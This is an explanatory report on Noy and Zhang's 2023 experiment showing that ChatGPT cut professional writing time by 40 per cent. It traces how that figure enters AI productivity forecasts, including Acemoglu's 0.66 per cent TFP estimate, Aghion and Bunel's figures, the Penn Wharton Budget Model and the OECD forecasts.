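# How Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT Writing Experiment Is Used in Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects

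## What the experiment measured

In July 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, two economics doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* in *Science*. They reported that access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, cut the time professionals took to complete short writing tasks by 40 per cent. Economists have since used that figure in forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output. The most prominent of these forecasts is Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI".

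A new technology has left little trace in national statistics, so forecasters can instead estimate how much of the economy's work AI can help with, estimate how much it saves on that work, and multiply the two. Studies of job descriptions supplied the first estimate. The second required comparing people working with and without the technology, and few researchers had done that by early 2023. *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the evidence that May and drew on a study of programmers, a study of call-centre operators, Korinek's own estimate for economists, and the first draft of Noy and Zhang's paper. Only Noy and Zhang's study was a randomised experiment covering several white-collar occupations.

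### Productivity, levels and growth

Forecasts of AI's effect use two measures of productivity, and a figure for one can't be used as a figure for the other. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output for a given amount of labour and capital together, where capital includes equipment, buildings and software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares three firms that dig trenches. The first employs ten people, who dig a mile a day by hand. The second digs a mile a day with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have the same TFP. The third digs a mile and a half a day with two people and an excavator, so it has higher TFP than the other two. Similarly, firms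 that spend heavily on AI equipment can raise output per hour by more than they raise TFP.

A forecast can also be about either the level of productivity or its growth rate. Suppose productivity would grow by 1.5 per cent a year without AI. If AI makes the economy 5 per cent more productive over ten years, with no further gains, growth runs at about 2 per cent a year for the decade and then returns to 1.5, and the economy stays 5 per cent ahead of where it would have been. If AI instead raises yearly growth to 2 per cent permanently, the economy is also 5 per cent ahead after ten years, but it is 10 per cent ahead after twenty and the gap is still widening. During the first decade, nobody could use the productivity figures to tell which case was occurring.

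Baily and colleagues associate the level effect with people doing their current work more efficiently, and the growth effect with faster innovation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* between innovations that raise productivity growth only while adoption spreads and those with a longer-lasting effect. A technology has the longer-lasting effect if it keeps improving and prompts further inventions, or if it makes research cheaper. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI does both. An experiment in which people write press releases with one version of one chatbot bears only on the level effect.

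### The design

Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers. Managers made up a little over 40 per cent of the sample. On average, the participants had worked in their occupation for about ten years and earned roughly $70,000 a year.

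Each participant did two writing tasks specific to their occupation, each designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails, such as a message to staff about a reorganisation. Most participants said they had done similar work before and rated the tasks as realistic. They earned $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses for quality, an average of about $17 an hour, compared with the usual $12 on Prolific.

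Between the first and second tasks, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants to register for ChatGPT, gave them some guidance on using it, and allowed them to use it on the second task if they found it useful. The version was GPT-3.5, and the sessions ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023. The other half had to register for Overleaf, an online text editor that was not particularly useful for the task, so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up. The first task gave a baseline for each person, so the researchers could compare changes within individuals as well as differences between the groups.

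Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the texts on a scale of 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Three graders read each text, and they earned more if their grades agreed with those of other graders. Their agreement was moderate, with an average correlation of 0.44 between two graders of the same text. Time was measured more reliably than quality. The main time figures come from participants' own reports, but the software also saved a copy of each text every minute, and this objective measure of activity gave very similar results.

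More people dropped out of the ChatGPT group (11 per cent) than the control group (6 per cent), which could distort the comparison if those who left differed from those who stayed. Noy and Zhang calculated bounds on the possible distortion and judged their results highly robust to it.

### The results

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the group with access to ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, a 40 per cent reduction. Noy and Zhang's March 2023 working paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had 444 participants and reported a reduction of 10 minutes, or 37 per cent, so a forecast that cites this draft may use a slightly lower figure.

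The sampling error is larger than that difference. ChatGPT reduced the time taken by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual times spread around their average), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.95. Converted into minutes at the same rate, that interval is about 8 to 14, or a time saving of 30 to 52 per cent.

A time saving is also easy to confuse with a gain in speed. Someone who needs 40 per cent less time per task can finish 1.67 tasks in the time one used to take, so their output per hour rises by 67 per cent. Baily and colleagues loosely described the result as writing tasks done "twice as fast", which would require a 50 per cent time saving.

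Quality also rose by 18 per cent, or 0.45 standard deviations, with the average grade going from about 3.8 to about 4.5. The gains in quality went mostly to weaker writers. People with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points, while those with high grades kept them, and both groups finished about 10 minutes sooner. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group but only 0.14 among those with access to ChatGPT. The 40 per cent time saving does not include the improvement in quality.

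These results come from the four-fifths of participants who could choose how long to spend. Noy and Zhang paid some of them $1 per grade point and gave others an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The results barely differed, so the time saving did not come from people settling for adequate work because they had no bonus to aim for. The remaining fifth had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. In this group, access to ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 standard deviations, but the group was small and the estimate was not statistically significant.

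Most of the saving came from people letting the chatbot write the text. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output unedited. Another 53 per cent said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and those who edited for longer did not get higher grades. Graders scored raw ChatGPT output as highly as the work of the people who had used it. GPT-3.5 needed almost no help on these tasks, so the time saving may not carry over to work where a person has to check or rework the draft.

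### Access and use

The 40 per cent reduction in time is the difference between participants who were given access to ChatGPT and those who were not, whether or not they used it. In the group given access, 92 per cent managed to register and 80 per cent used ChatGPT on the second task. In the control group, 10 to 20 per cent also used it, since anybody could open the website (about a third of all participants had tried it before the experiment). The random assignment therefore changed what 60 to 70 per cent of people did, and the average saving of 11 minutes is diluted by the rest, whose behaviour did not change.

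For this reason Noy and Zhang call their estimates lower bounds on the effect of using ChatGPT. In the paper's supplement, they correct for the dilution with two-stage least squares, a standard method. The simplest form of the correction divides the 11 minutes by the difference in use between the groups, which gives 16 to 18 minutes, or very roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the control group's average. This assumes that the offer of ChatGPT made no difference to people who ignored it.

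The right figure for a forecast depends on whether the forecast already accounts for how much people will use AI. If it multiplies by the share of work on which people will use AI, the right figure is the effect of use. The 40 per cent figure is then too low, because using it would count some non-use twice. If the forecast assumes only that workers have access, 40 per cent is the right kind of number, at least for tasks like these.

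### The authors' limits

Noy and Zhang acknowledge that few tasks are like these. The assignments called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which is arguably what ChatGPT does best. They required no knowledge of a particular company or customer and no precise factual accuracy. A short, self-contained prompt could describe each one in full, whereas much real work begins with a vague objective and somebody has to decide what to do. The pay was also unusual, because bonuses rewarded generic quality and finishing early carried no penalty. Office workers are more often working towards a promotion, so they may benefit from visible effort or a personal style, and ChatGPT is less help with either.

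Most of these features followed from the method. The researchers needed short tasks that they could explain to anonymous people online, and checking the facts in open-ended research assignments would have exceeded their budget for graders. Some of the limits also came from GPT-3.5, which could not look anything up. Noy and Zhang point out that newer versions were already more accurate and that some could search the internet.

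Noy and Zhang expected the direct effects in the real economy to be "somewhat lower" than in the experiment, and expected ChatGPT to work more as a complement to people than as a replacement for their effort. They put no number on the reduction and called its size an open question. Noy gave the reason in July 2023 to MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*: at work, people also have to check facts and write the prompts. So the 40 per cent understates what use of ChatGPT did in the experiment and probably overstates what the same tool would have done across ordinary writing jobs. Nothing in the paper settles which error is larger. (Later sections take up newer evidence on how far the result generalises.)

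The study came closest to measuring ordinary work in two follow-up surveys. Two weeks after the experiment, 34 per cent of the group that had been given ChatGPT had used it in their jobs in the past week, against 18 per cent of the control group. After two months the shares were 42 and 27 per cent. Noy and Zhang read the lasting gap as a sign that unfamiliarity was holding people back, which seems right, since one short session changed behaviour for two months. People who used ChatGPT at work rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5 in the two-week survey, down from 4.4 in the experiment.

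Participants who did not use ChatGPT at work fell into three groups of about equal size. Some did not know about it or had no account. Others had employers who forbade it, or usually could not access it during the day. The rest said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their particular setting; one said their writing was "very specifically tailored" to customers and drew on real-time information. The surveys recorded whether people used ChatGPT and how useful they found it, but not how much time it saved them, so there is no figure from the participants' own jobs to compare with the experiment's 40 per cent time saving.

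### No forecast in the paper

The paper does not estimate what share of the economy's work resembles the experiment's tasks, or how ChatGPT would affect aggregate TFP, labour productivity or GDP. Noy and Zhang warned in the March draft that an experiment captures only direct, immediate effects, and that adjustments in labour markets and production could reinforce or counteract them. The *Science* version discusses some of these adjustments. If ChatGPT makes a service cheaper, customers may buy much more of it, as Noy and Zhang think plausible for programming, or hardly any more, as may be the case for advertising. Wages will depend on whether the people who work alongside ChatGPT need scarce expertise or only basic skills. Firms may also take a long time to decide which uses of it they accept.

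Zhang made the same point to MIT News, saying that estimating effects on wages, employment and shifts between sectors would require "pieces of evidence that aren't in our paper". According to the article, Noy and Zhang hoped to study the wider economic consequences next. No such study seems to have followed. The only working paper on Noy's CV (2025) is a separate project with other co-authors, and MIT's *Improving the workplace of the future* (2025), a profile of Zhang, describes research on irregular work schedules and offshoring.

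Neither author appears to have commented publicly on the forecasts that use their figure, though a remark in a seminar or an interview would be easy to miss. In the 2025 profile, Zhang called the study one of the earliest pieces of evidence on the subject and said it had helped to provide "concrete data", but she did not mention forecasts. They almost certainly know about the attention. Equitable Growth, a research centre that has funded Zhang, notes on its page *Whitney Zhang* that the Economic Report of the President cited her work on generative AI in both 2024 and 2025. In the March 2023 draft, Noy and Zhang thank Acemoglu for his comments, so he knew of the experiment early.

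## How Acemoglu turned the result into a forecast of 0.66 per cent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, circulated the first draft of his forecast in April 2024, nine months after Noy and Zhang's article appeared in *Science*. The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version online that October and in print the next year. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) predicts that AI will raise TFP by "no more than" 0.66 per cent over ten years. He calculates this figure by multiplying four numbers, one of which comes mostly from Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent.

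### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose one part of an efficient economy becomes slightly more productive. By Hulten's theorem, total productivity then rises by that gain times the part's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 5 per cent of GDP and becomes 1 per cent more productive, TFP for the whole economy rises by 0.05 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write the theorem as

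d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP, "d log" means a small proportional change, and Σ means the sum over all producers. If an improvement affects only a producer's labour, λᵢ is instead the producer's wage bill divided by GDP.

The theorem holds because, in an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth the same in every use. Otherwise, somebody could raise output by moving an hour from one use to another. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, firms and customers shift some labour and spending in response, but small shifts between uses of equal value add almost nothing, so nearly all the gain comes from the resources saved on the task, valued at their market price. (This is an application of the envelope theorem.) A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know which firms supply which others, or how readily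 customers switch between products.

All of this depends on the change being small. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4 per cent of US GDP. The formula gives the two equal weight, but losing a large part of the electricity supply would do far more damage than losing the same part of Walmart. They estimate that effects of this kind almost tripled the cost of the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output. For large improvements, the formula usually overstates the gain. If an economy needs both electricity and shops, the supply of one limits how much output rises when the other becomes much cheaper.

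### The four factors

To apply the theorem to AI, Acemoglu (2024) needs the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI will affect within ten years and the average cost saving on those tasks. He says accurate estimates of either are impossible and calls his numbers suggestive. He builds each estimate from two factors.

Acemoglu takes the share of exposed tasks from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rate 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Acemoglu uses an index that estimates how much of each task AI could do, in steps of 25 percentage points, allowing for software that developers might build on top of current models. He counts a task as exposed only if the estimate is above 50 per cent, combines the tasks into occupations and weights the occupations by total pay.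 Exposed work comes to 20 per cent of pay, which he treats as 20 per cent of GDP. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, disputes this figure.

AI may be able to do a task but cost more than it saves. To estimate the share of such tasks that would be profitable to automate, Acemoglu uses *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, or AI that interprets images. They give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, for whom checking ingredients makes up about 6 per cent of their work. A camera system for this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run. In their main calculation, a system costs $1.765 million to implement and about $243,000 a year to maintain, plus the costs of data and computing. They compared such costs with pay for 414 vision tasks across US businesses and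 found that automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for 23 per cent of that pay.

Acemoglu applies this 23 per cent to all exposed tasks, not just writing. He writes that "This is not an innocuous step" and that he has no other source for the number. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* defends this kind of extrapolation by arguing that computer vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects, since firms must pay to adapt either kind of system to their own work.

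The 23 per cent figure may not transfer well, though. Svanberg and colleagues modelled systems that replace a worker on a task, and deliberately left out systems that only assist one. Their figure is also the share that would be profitable to automate at the costs of the time, if each firm built its own system. Acemoglu treats it as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years, and his baseline does not include the fall in computing costs that Svanberg and colleagues explore.

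The vision study's costs are a poor match for Noy and Zhang's experiment in particular, where participants only had to register for a website. The study's closest case is perhaps a "bare-bones" one with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, which raises the profitable share to 49 per cent. With that share, Acemoglu's forecast would be about 1.4 per cent instead of 0.66.

With 23 per cent, AI affects 4.6 per cent of GDP (0.20 × 0.23). On this work Acemoglu assumes a labour cost saving of 27 per cent, the factor that contains Noy and Zhang's result. But a person who writes faster still needs an office and a computer, so the saving applies only to the part of the cost that goes to workers. Acemoglu multiplies by a labour share of 0.535, which reduces the 27 per cent labour cost saving to an overall cost saving of 14.4 per cent. The whole forecast is then

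0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

Out of every $100 of GDP, $20 comes from tasks that AI could largely do. Using AI is profitable for tasks that account for $4.60 of this, and $2.46 of that goes to workers. Saving 27 per cent of the $2.46 gives 66 cents. Because the forecast multiplies these factors, an error of a tenth in any one of them changes it by a tenth.

Acemoglu puts the yearly equivalent at about 0.064 percentage points of TFP growth (dividing 0.66 by ten gives 0.066). The forecast is for a one-time rise in the level of TFP, spread over ten years, so the extra growth would stop after that unless AI affected more tasks or saved more on each.

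GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity encourages investment in equipment and buildings, and this extra capital raises output further. If capital grows at the same rate as output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income, so a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent raises GDP by roughly 1 per cent.

The April 2024 draft gave the TFP gain as 0.71 per cent, and some discussions of the forecast still quote that number.

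### The two studies behind the 27 per cent

The labour cost saving is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent and the 14 per cent from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023). The second study followed customer-service workers at a company that gave some of them an AI assistant before others. Those with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more customer problems per hour. The gains went mainly to less experienced and weaker workers, and the best fifth did not improve. Acemoglu calls this study the only one he knows of that examined generative AI in a real business with a careful experimental design.

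By taking a simple average, Acemoglu in effect assumes that half of the affected work resembles writing a press release and the other half resembles answering customers' questions. Neither study supports these weights, and changing them would change the forecast considerably. The forecast would be about 0.34 per cent using only the customer-service figure and 0.98 per cent using only Noy and Zhang's. Noy and Zhang contribute 40 of the 54 percentage points in the sum, so nearly three-quarters of the 0.66 per cent comes from their experiment.

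Acemoglu also describes a third study, in which Peng and colleagues (2023) gave freelance programmers access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Programmers with Copilot finished their task in 56 per cent less time. Acemoglu leaves this result out of the baseline. Averaging all three studies would raise the forecast to about 0.90 per cent.

The programming task suited the tool unusually well. Participants had to write a basic web server in JavaScript, a popular language. Acemoglu points out that ready-made JavaScript routines are easy to find and were already in the model's training data. A company's programmers more often have to change a large body of code that the model has never seen. That seems a fair reason to exclude the study, but a similar objection applies to Noy and Zhang's self-contained and fairly generic writing tasks, which he kept. If Acemoglu had excluded both studies,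 his forecast would have been 0.34 per cent.

He also sets aside the 18 per cent improvement in quality that Noy and Zhang found. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a slight, statistically insignificant decline in quality as judged by customers, so the two studies do not agree on a gain. The improvement would also be hard to price, because we can't tell from a higher grade how much more an employer would pay for the text. Still, it was probably worth something, and treating its value as zero lowers the forecast.

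The forecast would also be higher if it used the effect of using ChatGPT instead of the effect of having access to it. The effect of use fits Acemoglu's formula better, because the formula's profitable share already removes work on which AI would be unprofitable. Replacing the 40 per cent with the very rough 60 to 70 per cent for actual use, and leaving the customer-service figure unchanged, would give a forecast of between 0.9 and 1.0 per cent.

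### Time saved and output gained

The two figures in the average measure different things. Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent is a reduction in the time each task takes, while the 14 per cent is an increase in the number of problems resolved per hour. A time saving of s multiplies output per hour by 1/(1 − s), so a 40 per cent saving raises output per hour by 67 per cent. Conversely, a 14 per cent increase in output per hour reduces the time per task by 12.3 per cent.

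Economists often avoid the problem by measuring changes in logarithms, which give the same size whether one looks at time or at output. Noy and Zhang's result is then 0.51 and the customer-service result is 0.13. The choice of measure hardly matters for small changes, since a time saving of 2 per cent is about 0.02 in logarithms and about 2 per cent more output. But a time saving of 40 per cent is 0.51 in logarithms and 67 per cent more output.

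Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) make their own forecast in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. In its *Supplemental Appendix*, they object that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel (2024), mixed units by treating a 40 per cent time saving as a 40 per cent gain in productivity. This works as an approximation in logarithms when the saving is small, but understates the gain when the saving is large.

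They collected seven studies to show the size of the problem and converted each result into extra output per hour. Three were the studies Acemoglu discusses. The other four were Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) on management consultants, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) on writing and comprehension tasks in the UK, Cui and colleagues (2024) on programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another firm, and Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) on programmers at Ant Group in China.

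| Study | Work | Result as reported | Converted to extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer service | 15% more output | 15% |
| Peng and colleagues | Programming | 56% less time | 126% |
| Noy and Zhang | Professional writing | 40% less time | 67% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consulting | 39% more output | 39% |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Writing and comprehension | 29% less time | 41% |
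| Cui and colleagues | Programming | 26% more output | 26% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Programming | 0.53 in logarithms | 70% |

(The customer-service figure is 15 per cent here because the published version of that study revised it from 14.)

The results as reported average 37 per cent. Filippucci and colleagues give an average of 57 per cent for the converted column, though its seven entries average about 55. Without the three programming studies, the reported results average 31 per cent and the converted ones 41 per cent. The converted entries also don't all measure the same thing, since the 39 per cent for consultants refers to the quality of their answers rather than the number they produced.

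Filippucci and colleagues assume a gain of 30 per cent in their own forecast instead of using the higher averages. They call this relatively conservative, partly because of the conversion and partly because several studies found better quality as well as faster work.

Filippucci and colleagues are right that the units are mixed, but converting everything to output per hour is only one way to make them consistent. The table below repeats Acemoglu's calculation in three consistent units, keeping his other factors and the 14 per cent he used. The totals in the last column are calculated here from the published figures, and neither Acemoglu nor Filippucci and colleagues report them.

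| Unit | Noy and Zhang | Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Average | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost saved | 40% | 12.3% | 26.1% | 0.64% |
| Logarithms | 0.511 | 0.131 | 0.321 | 0.79% |
| Output per hour | 66.7% | 14% | 40.3% | 0.99% |

Hulten's theorem cannot determine which row to use, because the rows differ only for changes too large for the theorem to be exact. The right row depends on what people do when a task becomes much cheaper.

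If the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, the cost saved is the right measure. A firm that puts out one press release for each product wants no more of them when they take 40 per cent less time to write, so it gains the hours its writers can now spend on other work. If people instead always spend the same share of their money on each task, firms order more press releases as they become cheaper, until total spending on them is back where it was. The extra ones are worth something, though less than the first, and the logarithm measures the combined gain. Output per hour is the right measure only if demand is more responsive still, so that firms spend a larger share of their money on press releases after the price falls.

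Baqaee and Farhi give a formula that covers all three cases, for an economy where labour is the only basic input and can move freely between tasks. If tasks with a combined share λ become A times as productive, and the rest do not change, output is multiplied by

[1 − λ + λA^(θ−1)]^(1/(θ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. When θ is 0 (fixed proportions) and λ is small, the gain is almost exactly λ times the cost saved. As θ approaches 1 (constant spending shares), the logarithm of output rises by λ times the logarithm of A. When θ is 2, the gain is λ times the extra output per hour. Acemoglu's model also includes capital, so the formula fits it only approximately.

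Acemoglu treats an elasticity of substitution between tasks of less than 1 as the plausible case. On that assumption the consistent total lies between 0.64 and 0.79 per cent, and his 0.66 is near the bottom of the range. A total of 0.99 would require an elasticity of about 2, meaning that firms spend more on writing in total when it becomes cheaper. Spending may rise in this way for some tasks, such as programming, where Noy and Zhang thought that customers might buy much more, but this is less plausible for the staff emails and short reports in their experiment.

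## Why other forecasts with the same input reach higher totals

Other economists have used Noy and Zhang's result in calculations much like Acemoglu's and reached totals about two to fourteen times his ten-year figure of 0.66 per cent. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points to TFP growth every year for ten years. That comes to 6.8 per cent over the decade, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

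They use Acemoglu's formula with their own values:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 per cent over ten years

The 60 per cent exposed share comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who worked from the abilities that occupations require rather than from lists of tasks. Their study gives no share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar.

Aghion and Bunel object that by keeping the profitable share at the computer vision study's 23 per cent, Acemoglu in effect assumes that costs won't fall for a decade. They assume costs fall by 22 per cent a year, the recent trend for computing, which raises the profitable share to about 50 per cent within ten years. Costs will surely fall somewhat, but this rate may be too high, since computing is only part of a system's cost and engineers' pay isn't falling that fast.

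Aghion and Bunel's 40 per cent labour cost saving is an average of three studies, one of which is Noy and Zhang's, whose own figure is also 40 per cent. They add back the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out, which has a figure of 56 per cent. They also raise the customer-service figure from 14 to 25 per cent, because the gains there grew in the months after workers received the assistant. These two figures average about 40 per cent on their own, so leaving out Noy and Zhang's experiment would barely change the forecast.

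### The tenfold gap, one factor at a time

The table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and changes one factor in each row to Aghion and Bunel's value. The last column is this report's calculation from the published figures.

| Factor changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
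| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.71% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

(The labour share differs only because Aghion and Bunel took it from Acemoglu's first draft.)

The four ratios multiply to give the whole gap, a factor of about 10.3 (3.00 × 2.17 × 1.48 × 1.07). On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for 47 per cent of the gap, the profitable share for 33 per cent, the labour cost saving for 17 per cent and the labour share for 3 per cent. If Aghion and Bunel's calculation used Acemoglu's labour cost saving of 27 per cent, the forecast would still be 0.46 percentage points a year, seven times his.

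Even the 17 per cent has little to do with Noy and Zhang's experiment. Both forecasts use 40 per cent for it, and their averages differ because the forecasters treated the other two studies differently. The experiment therefore explains essentially none of the disagreement, though it does affect the level of each forecast. If Noy and Zhang had found a time saving of 20 per cent, Acemoglu's total would have been about 0.42 per cent and Aghion and Bunel's about 5.7 per cent.

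Aghion and Bunel also give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, which they calculate by combining the lowest values they consider plausible and then the highest. The labour cost saving varies by a factor of 1.5 (27 to 40 per cent), while the exposed share varies by a factor of 3.7 (18.5 to 68 per cent) and the profitable share by 3.5 (23 to 80 per cent).

### The dispute over the exposure scores

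Forecasters disagree about exposure partly because they interpret the same ratings, by Eloundou and colleagues, differently. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) estimates that 40 per cent of US labour income is exposed to generative AI. Acemoglu's figure is 20 per cent.

Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do well. They scored the categories from 0 to 1, in equal steps, to compare the ratings with other measures. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages.

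| Part of the task AI could do | Score | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both forecasters mean to count a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it. But Acemoglu's rule treats a score of 0.5 as exactly half, so it excludes every task with that score. If AI could do 80 per cent of a task, Acemoglu counts it as not exposed, while Arnon gives it a weight of 0.7, the midpoint of its category. Arnon also gives more weight to tasks that AI could do almost completely.

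Arnon's reading seems better because it follows the original definitions of the categories, although he notes that their exact boundaries are unclear. His result also doesn't depend much on his choice of midpoints. Using the original scores directly as weights gives 38 per cent, and including tasks of which AI could do less than half gives 48 per cent. If the exposed share were 40 per cent and nothing else changed, Acemoglu's forecast would double to about 1.3 per cent.

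Doubling may go too far. GPT-3.5 did nearly all the writing for most of the people who used it in Noy and Zhang's experiment, so their tasks resemble the ones that AI could do almost completely. If AI can do only 60 per cent of a task, more is left for a person to do, and the time saving is probably smaller. Acemoglu's narrow definition, though apparently a misreading, happens to cover the tasks to which a time saving of about 40 per cent best applies.

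In his own forecast, Arnon keeps the profitable share of 23 per cent and assumes a labour cost saving of 25 per cent, rising to 40 per cent over the coming decades as the technology improves. With Acemoglu's labour share, the starting values would give a gain of about 1.2 per cent. Arnon adds a timetable based on how personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing spread. He projects that AI's contribution to yearly TFP growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032, then fade. In this forecast, TFP is 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075.

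The 25 per cent is a rough average of seven studies, including Noy and Zhang's. Leaving theirs out would lower it by one to three percentage points. The average also includes two results that don't measure savings in labour cost. One study found that help with writing a CV made applicants 8 per cent more likely to be hired, and another found that an AI interviewer led to 17 per cent more people starting jobs. Arnon's assumption that the saving will grow to 40 per cent affects his later totals far more than any one study does.

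### Adoption rates and the OECD forecasts

Economists at the OECD have produced a series of industry-by-industry forecasts. In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will raise annual US TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points over ten years, and annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 0.9 points. For each industry, they multiply a 30 per cent gain on exposed tasks by the share of the industry's tasks that are exposed and by the share of firms that will have adopted AI.

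The adoption rate takes the place of Acemoglu's profitable share. In a 2025 presentation of *Miracle or Myth*, the team set it at 23 or 40 per cent. The lower rate is the share of US firms that used electricity ten years after the technology became easy to use, and the higher one corresponds to computers and the internet. (It is a coincidence that 23 per cent is also the profitable share in the computer vision study.)

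The 30 per cent gain is close to Acemoglu's 27 per cent, and Noy and Zhang's estimate contributes little to it. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, describe it as the average of the three most precisely estimated effects. Based on the standard errors that Filippucci and colleagues published in 2026, those effects would come from the studies of customer service, consulting, and writing and comprehension in the UK, and their average is 28 per cent. Noy and Zhang's estimate is the fourth most precise, and adding it raises the average to 31 per cent.

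How the OECD team uses the 30 per cent matters more. Unlike Acemoglu, they do not multiply it by the labour share but treat all of it as a gain in TFP, because people use computers and office space while they work, and finishing sooner saves these too. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, someone who finished 11 minutes earlier also stopped needing the desk and the laptop 11 minutes earlier. This argument holds if firms then fit more work into the same offices, which seems plausible over ten years. Removing the labour share from Acemoglu's formula would raise his forecast to about 1.2 per cent, a bigger change than replacing his 27 per cent with 40.

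The OECD team's share of exposed tasks is hard to reconcile with the gain it assumes on them, however. The team counts a task as exposed if raters judged that AI would at least halve the time it takes, but assumes an average gain of only 30 per cent on those tasks. Noy and Zhang's writing tasks, with a time saving of 40 per cent, would narrowly fail to count as exposed, though they would pass if one used the larger effect on people who actually used ChatGPT. Either the raters were too optimistic and fewer tasks are exposed, or the 30 per cent is too low.

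Filippucci and colleagues estimate the gain in each industry, then use a model of the whole economy to combine the gains. When law firms or software companies become more productive, their customers' costs fall too, which raises the total. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, leave out this effect and just multiply rounded versions of the OECD factors, which gives 0.18 points a year.

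The model also allows for the Baumol effect, which lowers the total. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper but people don't want much more of it, spending shifts towards work that AI has barely improved, and slow-growing industries become a larger part of the economy. In the 2026 version, which covers 65 US industries, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points to yearly TFP growth. They find that the Baumol effect stays small if customers switch readily enough between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely. Raising adoption from 40 to 60 per cent, to match the pace at which mobile phones spread, would by itself raise the earlier maximum from 0.6 to 0.9 points.

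The forecast for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, shows how much a country's gains depend on AI adoption and its mix of industries. Filippucci and colleagues project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the US and the UK, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. They assume the same 30 per cent gain everywhere, so these differences don't come from the task studies. The industries most exposed to AI, including finance and professional services, make up about a quarter of the US economy but about 15 per cent of Japan's and Italy's.

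*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), the most recent forecast in the series, covers the OECD and G20 countries and still lists Noy and Zhang among its sources. In its main scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, depending on the country. Unlike most earlier forecasts, it counts only gains from further adoption, not those firms have already made.

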